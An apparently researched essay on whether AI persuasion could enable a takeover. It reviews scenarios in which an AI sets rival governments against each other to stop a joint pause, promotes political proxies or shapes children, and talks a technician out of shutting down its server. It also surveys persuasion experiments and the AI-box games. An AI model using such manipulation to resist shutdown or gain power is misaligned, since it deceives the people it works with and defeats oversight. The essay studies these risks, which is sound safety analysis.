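This is above zero only if *q* is more than two thirds. If both governments start with *q* at 75%, they pause. An AI that lowers their confidence to 60% makes both carry on, although each would still prefer a joint pause. Each then sees the other carrying on and concludes that its adviser was right. The AI might need to frighten only one of them, because once one side carries on, the other has good reason to follow.

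The AI has an advantage here because the governments already distrust each other. A direct conversation between them could expose contradictory advice, and inspections would let each side check what the other was doing. With good enough inspections, *q* would depend much less on anybody's advice.

Christiano expects confusion to matter even if nobody takes the AI's side. If a government tried to shut down an AI, people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing the AI. Officials would then have to explain an emergency to a public that didn't know whom to believe. The AI could benefit without convincing anyone of its own version of events, as long as people stayed divided until it was too late to act.

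### Raising the next generation

If adults prove hard to persuade, an AI could concentrate on children. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* compares this with religion, which has grown more through births, conquest and official adoption than by converting individual adults, whose existing beliefs make them harder to persuade. An AI would need years of contact with children, perhaps as a tutor or companion, and parents and schools would have to allow it. The basic technology exists, since a chatbot that can teach children can also give them opinions.

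This would be a very slow way to take over. A seven-year-old can't vote in most countries for another 11 years. If every child now aged seven or under and every child born later came to share an AI's values, they would make up half the electorate in roughly 40 years, assuming people spend about 60 years as adults. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so many generations of AI would have to pursue the same plan. The children would also have to keep those values through adolescence, when people often reject what trusted adults taught them.

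Slow influence may matter more as a side effect than as a deliberate strategy. Children who grow up asking AI for advice may find it normal to let AI make decisions, even if no AI tried to bring that about. An AI that later tried to steer them would have less persuading to do.

### Takeover by persuasion

Writers who describe an AI taking over a country through persuasion usually combine several of these routes. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that there is something close to an efficient market for power, in which anyone who starts to gain an unusual amount provokes resistance. On this view, while a computer can be hacked suddenly, people notice that something strange is happening and adapt.

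The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enormous power anyway. An AI could support many ambitious people, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It wouldn't need to create a crisis, because mass unemployment caused by AI might create one. The essay also answers the objection that even dictators had to work within limits. Twentieth-century dictators could still order their subjects to build whatever weapons and infrastructure they wanted, and that might be all the AI needed.

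The historical examples show that one person can take over a state, but they are little help in estimating how often an attempt would succeed. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. Supporting many of them would raise the chance that one succeeds, but also the chance that someone reveals the plan. A successful proxy might need the AI's advice only until he took office. He would then have an army and a police force, and could decide to switch the AI off. The essay suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but this doesn't explain how the AI would control the dictator. The essay presents the scenario as a lower bound on what persuasion could achieve rather than as the expected route to a takeover, because a superintelligence would probably have faster options.

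One reader asks what an AI would do with a country if it still couldn't run an economy without people. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI safety had been solved, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots were ready. The plan would work only if people believed that falsehood for years, and anyone studying the AI during that time might find evidence against it.

In a scenario by Kastner, an AI called Agent-5 helps its company's chief executive rise gradually through politics. The chief executive takes credit for the benefits Agent-5 seems to bring, some of which are real. An earlier version ended in a military coup, but Kastner changed it after deciding that an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed. Agent-5 is superhuman at politics, but Kastner suggests that an AI no better than the best human politicians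 might be enough if it also knew extremely well what everyone involved wanted and believed. Its advantage would then come more from information than from eloquence. This also assumes that opponents don't have a similar AI.

Christiano's scenario depends on much more powerful systems. According to BetaKit, he said at the second lecture that in four years there could be billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the chance of a takeover in that time nearer to 10% than 1%. He expects such systems to have other advantages besides politics and persuasion, so they would not have to win a country over. They could hack computers and seize infrastructure while people were still arguing about whether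 to shut them down. According to BetaKit, he also worries that AI could disrupt the coordination a shutdown would require. This part of his scenario is less demanding than the chief executive's rise to power, because preventing agreement is generally easier than producing it. His assumptions about the AIs' speed and scale are more doubtful.

All these scenarios would change if everybody had access to equally persuasive AI. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that more people would then compete for influence, which would spread power more evenly. A reply points out that a few companies own the machines and could use them to concentrate power instead. Davidson also worries about leaders who get powerful AI and deny it to their opponents. He thinks such leaders would need less human support, too. A president who wants to remove the checks on his power currently needs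 officials and soldiers to cooperate, and has to give them a plausible justification. AI officials and military robots might follow his instructions without one. Davidson thinks a plot could succeed if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Losing control without a manipulator

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their society even if no AI tried to take it. Notes on a talk about the paper (*Toronto AI Safety Meetup*, 2025) contrast this with the standard story, in which AIs become more powerful, seek influence and defeat humanity. In the paper's account, humanity still loses, but through people and organisations that already have influence using increasingly powerful AI.

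States, firms and cultures have depended on people to keep them going. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and songs and political ideas need people to make them and pass them on. This dependence gives ordinary people some power even where their formal rights are weak. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. The regime could not make the country function without these people, but sufficiently capable AI could have replaced them.

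In the interview *Martin Wolf on Democratic Capitalism After Trump*, the *Financial Times* commentator says that industrial economies created an educated working class that could organise easily, and that its power put tremendous pressure on governments to become democratic. He thinks this foundation of democracy has been weakening for some time, and that social media and now AI make it harder for people to organise politically as they used to.

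If AIs did most of the work in an economy, people would still have the right to strike, but striking would no longer give them much leverage. If human workers produce 90% of an economy's output and half of them stop, output falls by about 45%, which few governments could ignore. If people produce only 5% and AIs produce the rest, a strike by every worker in the country reduces output by only 5%. This comparison is rough because it ignores that some jobs are much harder to replace than others.

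This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it, because each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and an official relies on an AI because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The Toronto notes describe a possible future in which people manage AIs or do make-work, spend time with AI companions, and know less first-hand about what is happening around them. Letting AI run things comes to be seen as best practice.

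People have usually been able to use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government regulate firms, and workers can strike against a government. Gradual disempowerment would be hardest to reverse if people lost influence over all these institutions at about the same time. Qureshi interviewed Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, who doubts that existing checks and balances will carry over to AI. They developed over centuries to work at human speed, and a vast AI workforce might bypass them. Qureshi says she thinks the important political question may become whether elections still matter.

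One objection is that governments already look after many people they don't need. Pensioners produce little and rarely fight, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have children who expect to become pensioners, and their governments still depend on workers, so they aren't a very good test of what would happen if nearly everyone were economically unnecessary.

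Countries with a lot of oil may be a better comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Saudi Arabia has remained an absolute monarchy, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. So a government that doesn't need its people's money may keep answering to them if its institutions are already strong enough. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army.

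It is also unclear why people with good AI advisers would let all this happen. If the AIs faithfully served their users, voters could ask them to spot the danger and help organise against it. A defender of the argument would answer that people can't always escape a problem they know about. A firm that kept its human staff to preserve their bargaining power might go bankrupt, and a country that did the same might fall behind its rivals. Whether this is right depends on how strong the competition is and whether governments can agree to limit it. Countries have sometimes accepted higher costs to protect their citizens, for example by banning child labour, but they still needed those citizens at the time.

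## How persuasive are AI systems now, and does it carry over into ordinary life?

An AI trying to win over officials, recruit helpers or set two governments against each other would need to be good at changing minds. Current systems are already good at this in short typed conversations, where they move people's stated opinions further than champion debaters do, according to the best experiment on the question. There is much less evidence of AI changing opinions in ordinary life, and researchers disagree about which finding better reflects how persuasive AI is.

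### A contest with champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

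Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant first rated a policy for the UK, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising physician-assisted suicide or returning the Parthenon Marbles. A website then paired them at random with a human or an AI, without telling them which. Their partner argued for the policy in a typed conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The attitude shift is the change in stated agreement compared with that control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

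The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with instructions to persuade people by giving them information. The researchers went to some trouble to find good human opponents:

- The laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. One group was a representative sample. For another, 1,154 people competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth.
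- The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, picking the ones they expected to argue best, and averaged eight hours of paid research.
- The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

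Everyone except the representative sample could win up to £1,000 for being among the most persuasive in their group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
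| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. (They did slightly better in the experiment with the coached debaters, which is why the last row adds up to more.) This figure measures how far people moved, not the share who changed sides. For example, someone who moves from 40 to 53 goes from opposing a policy to just about supporting it. Among people who began opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the different human groups.

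Averages can hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest scorer among the laypeople and debaters was a coached debater, at 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI average. That method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16. The AI systems also led on all ten policies, by at least 3 points on each.

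### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In board games, people have improved by studying programs that beat them. To test whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and gave each about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

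This led them to write messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. But the attitude shift they produced rose by only 1 point, an increase small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5).

Coaching could not make human debaters write as much or as fast as the AI. A debater in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Over six replies, that comes to about 320 words against more than 1,700. To remove this advantage, the researchers told the models to keep their messages to about 51 words, corrected the target each day if the models overshot, and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

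Slowing the AI also made it seem more human. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only about half as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. The groups of humans and AIs that made more claims changed more minds, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. But this is a correlation across a small number of averages, and the handicap changed length, speed and number of claims at the same time. Judging by the figures, the coached debaters also made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed AI. They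 apparently persuaded more with each claim, or did something else well that the count leaves out.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive and treats the cap on speed and length as an artificial constraint. It is artificial, since nobody who wanted to persuade people with an AI would slow it down, but it helps explain what the AI is good at. These models beat the experts by saying much more in the same time, not by finding better words or understanding the other person more deeply. That advantage would help less where nobody wants long replies. An average AI reply would take about two minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

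The number of claims also makes it harder to say what kind of influence this is. Persuasion requires that people be able to inspect a claim and reject it. Anyone could do that with one of the AI's claims, but it made 37 in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check them at that rate. Some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the humans did, while others made far less accurate ones. A person who gives in because there is so much evidence, without being able to tell whether it is true, is relying more on trust than on judgement.

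Some features of the experiment held the humans back. They could not paste in prepared passages, because the researchers had disabled copying to keep out AI-written text, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. They also could not use their faces and voices, as a canvasser can in ordinary life. How much this matters is uncertain, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. They also acknowledge that being more persuasive than a stranger is different from being more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

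### Pennies for charity

People can state an opinion about the monarchy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured whether they would give up money. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the same charity from 2016 to 2023.

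The researchers changed the AI's instructions for this task, telling it to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. Earlier work had found that the fact-heavy style that best changes opinions is less effective at getting people to take political action, and that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p compared with the control group, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.4p, which made the AI nearly three times as effective. In the November revision, the figures are 21.3p and 6.6p, or slightly more than three times. These ratios are imprecise because the canvassers' true effect in the June version could plausibly have been anything from nothing to 12.8p, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any answer. It is much more certain that the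 AI did better. More people donated after talking to it, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

The sums were tiny. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because we may not learn much about real donations from decisions about fractions of a pound. The canvassers' record supports this objection. AppcoUK's team raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, while participants in the experiment could give at most £1. They had also only just received that £1. Giving some of it away is a real action, but a much smaller one than changing a will or disobeying an employer.

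### Why earlier studies found a tie

A year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of other studies, that pooled seven comparisons from 2023 to 2025. By Linch's account, they found no significant difference between humans and language models. Tadepalli adds that the results varied wildly from study to study, so AI could have clearly lost in some studies and clearly won in others even if the average difference was zero.

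Most of the variation depended on which model the researchers used, what topic it argued about, and whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used much more recent models than most earlier studies and had all of them hold conversations, which helps to explain the newer results. They also used far stronger human opponents, which should have made it harder for the AI to win. Before their study, the evidence for an AI advantage mostly concerned ordinary people working online. They cite Salvi and colleagues' 2025 study of GPT-4 among those suggesting that AI might match or surpass such people.

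Another large study from 2025 shows what makes an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The average shift was around 10 points. They then compared several ways of raising it:

- Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. If an untrained model shifted people by 10 points, this would add about 5 more.
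- Instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Telling the model to pack in facts worked best.
- Larger models were more persuasive, but this mattered less than training.
- Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes, age, sex and so on made little difference.

Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Simon studies the social effects of AI at Oxford.

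The weak effect of personal data is some evidence against the common idea that an AI would manipulate people by exploiting their private weaknesses. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the study tested only fairly crude information about people who were discussing politics with a stranger. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would have information that a list of demographics leaves out. But the most persuasive systems so far have relied little on personal information.

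Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of well-established ones. A company that trained a model only to change minds could therefore make it less accurate.

In the third important study of 2025, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Tadepalli reports effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, and the AIs again persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. The real elections make this study closer to ordinary life than an argument about museum exhibits. But political advertisements change very few minds. If an advertisement moved voters by half a point,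 an AI four times as effective would move them by two points.

### How long the shifts last

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everybody from their four experiments back and asked the same questions again. In the opinion experiments, usually after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The effects of the human persuaders had also faded substantially. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after a median of four and a half months, and the original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main results.

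Other effects have lasted better, at least over a shorter period. Linch describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. The experiment did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders. The two results may not conflict, because two months is shorter than five. A belief about what happened may also stay changed more easily, once somebody has answered the arguments for it, than a view about immigration, which people hear discussed every week.

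How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A company that hopes to change a country's views on pensions needs people to stay persuaded for years, so it would have to keep talking to them. A campaign needs to persuade voters only until polling day, and the AI that wants its server left running needs the technician to believe it only until six o'clock. Short-lived persuasion could therefore achieve a lot for an AI that seeks irreversible decisions, but not for one that has to keep a whole population compliant. We don't know whether repeated conversations build on one another or stop working after the first few. Participants in the opinion experiments could return for more sessions, but within each experiment every session covered a different policy.

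### Outside the experiment

Researchers pay participants in persuasion studies to read every message. Simon thinks this removes the main difficulty, because persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting somebody's attention is hard. He adds that changing a view people already hold is harder still. Tadepalli agrees about attention, writing in his essay's subtitle that AIs can out-debate you but can't make you listen.

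A campaign's total effect depends on how many people pay attention to it as well as how far each person shifts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign texts 1,000 voters and 20 of them have a full conversation with its AI. If each shifts by 13 points, the total effect is 260 points. If all 1,000 instead see a short advertisement that shifts each of them by half a point, the total is 500 points, nearly twice as much, although the advertisement is 26 times weaker per person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly argue that exposure can matter more than skill for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message online varies far more than how persuasive it is. They also acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from people who aren't taking part in a paid survey.

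Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI could persuade a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI's messages cost almost nothing to produce, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because most of the money goes to reaching people.

In ordinary life, people also hear opposing arguments. Participants in the opinion experiments heard one persuader argue one side, while a voter hears from rival parties, newspapers, relatives and perhaps a rival party's AI. If both sides use equally good systems, their effects may largely cancel, so that the public hears more arguments but its opinions end up roughly where they started. These experiments don't show what happens when a second AI replies to the first.

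Tadepalli takes the lack of visible effects as evidence that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He argues that if the models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, we should see the effects, since every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them. He thinks this matters beyond persuasion, because persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer where people can compare test results with what happens in the world. If test scores are a poor guide to how persuasive AI is, they may also be a poor guide to its ability to do research.

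The argument is a good one against very large effects, but weaker against modest ones, which are extremely hard to see. Campaigns and covert operations reportedly do use AI to hold conversations with voters, so the question is whether it works. Suppose a campaign randomly chose which voters would get messages from its AI, and could somehow see how everybody voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between the two groups, by the usual statistical standard, it would need about

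2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000 voters in each group

If only a tenth of the voters replied to the AI, and it changed one in a hundred of their votes, the difference between the groups would shrink to one in a thousand. The campaign would then need 3.9 million voters in each group to detect it. An AI might therefore decide a close election without anybody being able to separate its effect from that of the weather or a late scandal, although any opinion poll would pick up one that changed the votes of half the electorate.

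Linch reaches a more moderate conclusion than Tadepalli. He distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans alive, and superhuman. His best guess is that current AI lies between the first and the second. He rates it this low despite its victory over world champions because he is grading a much wider skill than winning a 14-minute typed argument. That skill includes building relationships, holding the attention of millions, creating new ideologies and changing what a group regards as normal. His examples of the best humans include Bill Clinton talking politics in person and Henry Kissinger conducting diplomacy.

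Linch gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, and says he is moderately uncertain. Randomised trials are far better evidence than an impression on the narrow question of who wins a typed argument. But his impression covers more than that question, and the trials provide little evidence about whether an AI could build a political movement.

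### What the experiments don't allow

Experiments could also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers have to treat participants decently. They can't tell a model to invent a dying relative, threaten somebody or spend a year becoming their closest friend. Linch argues that the AI persuasion people fear in a takeover wouldn't be limited in this way. He points to the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts lied freely and seem to have been more persuasive than OpenAI's own tests of the same model would have suggested.

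The studies also fall short of the technology's limit in other ways. Published research lags behind the newest models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave their models instructions but did not report training them for persuasion, though such training had raised the effect by up to half in the *Science* experiments. The researchers have published only a few example conversations, partly because the full set, with a record of which ones worked, could help someone train a more persuasive model.

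Deceit and time would not necessarily help the AI. A participant in a 14-minute conversation has little chance to find out that a statistic was false, so an AI can make things up with little risk of being caught. Over a year, the other person can check, ask a friend, or notice that the advice keeps turning out badly. Long relationships may also make people more trusting, though Kirk and colleagues' trial left open whether attached users are easier to persuade. The single sessions in these experiments could therefore understate how persuasive a companion that seems honest would be over time, and overstate how persuasive one that lies carelessly would be.

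The objection about attention applies well to a campaign whose AI sends unwanted messages to strangers, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that people have chosen to consult, because the chatbot already has the kind of audience that a campaign has to pay to reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary conversations with chatbots shifted political views even though nobody had told the chatbot to persuade.

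The same is true on a smaller scale of the people who supervise AI systems at work. They need no enticement to read an AI's messages, because that is their job. They may do it every day for months, often when they are busy, and usually without a rival AI arguing the other side. Unlike the participants in these experiments, overseers are also experts on the system and have reason to be suspicious of it. None of the participants had to decide whether to trust the AI talking to them, or had anything important to lose by deciding wrongly.

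## How far beyond the best human persuaders could a superintelligence go?

Today's AI systems beat champion debaters by only 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the lead disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. A superintelligence might widen the lead, but manipulating people at will would take far more than that. People who argue about superhuman persuasion picture very different abilities, from making a slightly better sales pitch to controlling someone with a single sentence.

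### Levels of persuasion

The table separates these abilities, using the technician who is due to switch off the AI's server.

| Level | What the AI can do | What it could get from the technician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Convince people of well-supported points it is explaining | She accepts that the backup is incomplete |
| Ordinary | Persuade as well as a good car salesman, or a friend who wants a favour | She agrees to wait an hour |
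| Charismatic | Persuade as well as the most persuasive people in history, and give some followers entirely new goals | Over several months, she comes to devote her life to protecting the AI |
| Mass charismatic | Do this with huge numbers of people at once, adapting its approach to each | So do technicians at thousands of other sites |
| Hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | She attacks a colleague who reaches for the switch |
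| Total control | Make anybody do anything their body can do, using only words or sounds | A strange noise makes her left hand move an inch |

The steps between these levels differ greatly in difficulty. A charismatic AI could become mass charismatic without getting better at persuading one person. It would need only many copies and access to many people, and a government could obstruct it by limiting that access. A hypnotic AI would need to discover principles of human behaviour that nobody knows. Human hypnotists are a poor precedent because they depend on suggestible people in a suitable setting, and most experts think they can't make someone do just anything. Some of their subjects may also be playing along.

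### Why the ceiling might be high

Some people are far more persuasive than others. Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple cult, led more than 900 people to their deaths in Guyana in 1978, although many of them, including about 300 children, had no real choice. For decades, Bernard Madoff convinced experienced investors that his invented profits were real. Both men had ordinary human brains, and it would be a strange coincidence if such brains had already reached the limit of persuasion.

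However, these men could not persuade everyone. A cult that reaches a million people and recruits 1,000 of them has failed with 99.9%. Circumstances matter too. Rasputin gained influence over the last Tsarina of Russia largely because she believed he could heal her haemophiliac son, and people he had not won over murdered him. So the human record is good evidence that some people will do extreme things for a persuader, but not that a persuader can choose which people.

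An AI would also have resources that no cult leader has had. It could learn from millions of conversations at once and remember all of them. A fast AI could also draft thousands of replies in the few seconds a person has to come up with one, test them on a model of the listener, and send the best.

How much this search would gain depends on how the drafts vary. Suppose that they would shift the listener's opinion by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that their effects follow a bell curve. (These numbers are invented.) If the AI writes *n* drafts and sends the one it predicts will work best, the expected shift is

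10 + 2 × ρ × *E*ₙ

where *E*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve and ρ is the correlation between the AI's predictions and the true effects.

| Drafts | Shift with perfect predictions (ρ = 1) | Shift with poor predictions (ρ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.7 | 12.9 |

Going from a thousand drafts to a million adds about 3 points if the predictions are perfect, but only 1 if they are poor. However, assuming a bell curve rules out messages that are extremely rare and enormously powerful. If such messages exist, people could talk for centuries without finding one by chance, but a long enough search might find it.

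Some computer programs do have weaknesses of this kind. Researchers can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, with great confidence, by changing the picture so slightly that people see no difference. A simplified classifier shows how. Suppose it computes a score for "gibbon" by multiplying each number *x*ᵢ in the image by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding the results. If an attacker moves every number by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

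ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is also 0.01, the score rises by about 15, even though no single number has changed noticeably.

Human brains may have similar weak spots, but they would be much harder for an AI to find. Attackers usually need a classifier's weights, or permission to test it thousands of times. Nobody can read the weights of a brain, and people won't sit through thousands of strange test sentences. A sentence that worked on one person might also fail on the next, just as an attack on Windows usually fails on a Linux computer whose screen looks the same. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make those neurons sensitive to light and shine a lamp on the exposed brain. Causing a seizure, which is a breakdown of function,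 is also probably much easier than causing a purposeful act like walking over to a switch. The closest thing to an adversarial attack on people so far is Dezfouli and colleagues' system, which got participants to pick a target square over another square 70% of the time.

### The AI-box games

Some people propose keeping a superintelligence in a sealed computer, or "box", that can communicate with the outside world only through text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought it would persuade its human gatekeeper to let it out. When people told him they could just say no, he offered to play the AI himself, with the doubter as the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to get out.

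He wrote down detailed rules after the first two games, including these:

- The gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to release the AI. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- The AI player can promise anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up, but can resist in any way, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character.
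- The gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult friends.
- Neither player ever reveals what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. People then started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) reports that he played three more games, won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has revealed almost nothing about his method, except that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

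Even with a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. These gatekeepers were volunteers who found the question interesting, and the first two had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Still, the games suggest that people are bad at predicting whether they will give in. Other AI players have also won, including in the game described in a later account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

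Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. Garret, a critic on the forum LessWrong, objects that the players could have agreed to announce a win. A gatekeeper might also have given in because a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky denies using any such trick, but outsiders have only the players' word for it. He kept the conversations secret so that readers couldn't tell themselves that they would have resisted that particular argument. This is understandable, but the secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether they would have. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

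The game also differs from a real escape in ways that favour each side. The gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a man and that releasing him would harm nobody, whereas a real gatekeeper would have much more to lose. But a real AI could offer real cures or money, and would be cleverer than Yudkowsky. The rules also ban the simplest defences, such as ending the conversation or letting a committee decide. Prisoners rarely talk their way past their guards, even though they have strong reasons to try and prison security is far from perfect.

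### Ten words and a lifetime of interests

The economist Bryan Caplan says he is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, because ten words leave little room to explain, build trust or respond to doubts, however clever the speaker is. Similarly, a superhuman chess program would probably lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces.

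But Caplan's example is an extreme case, in which the AI gets only ten words to make him do the thing he has most reason to refuse. It is a good argument against total control but a weak one against the lower levels, because an AI could use thousands of words over several months and might need only a signature.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raises a broader objection in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think, because they check what they hear against what they already believe and ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Messages that go against their beliefs and interests therefore usually fail. One of his examples is Nazi propaganda, which is often cited as proof that a state can make people believe anything. After Hitler took power, antisemitic radio broadcasts increased hostility to Jews in places with a long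 history of antisemitism, but seem to have backfired where there was little.

This suggests that persuaders do best by encouraging inclinations people already have. That limits an AI less than it might seem, because people have many inclinations and the AI can choose among them. The technician may not want to help a machine, but she wants to go home on time and avoid blame for losing data. Mercier's evidence also comes from human persuaders, and mass propaganda couldn't answer each listener's doubts.

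### Diminishing returns and slow lessons

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the largest language models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. They had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American political issues, and measured the effect on nearly 26,000 people. Most of the difference between larger and smaller models disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic, which the best models already managed almost every time. These results weaken one reason to expect a superintelligence to be far more persuasive than today's systems, which is the idea that persuasiveness rises steadily with model size.

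Once an AI can write a competent paragraph, making the AI bigger doesn't make the paragraph much more convincing. There may be a limit to how much one paragraph can change a stranger's political views, whoever writes it. This result covers single messages from models not trained to persuade. It applies less well to conversations, in which an AI can answer objections, or to an AI that knows the reader well.

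An AI also needs practice to improve. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields like coding and mathematics because they offer plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Persuasion offers few of these. Testing a program often gives a clear pass or fail within seconds, but a person may take weeks to act on a conversation and may not know why they did.

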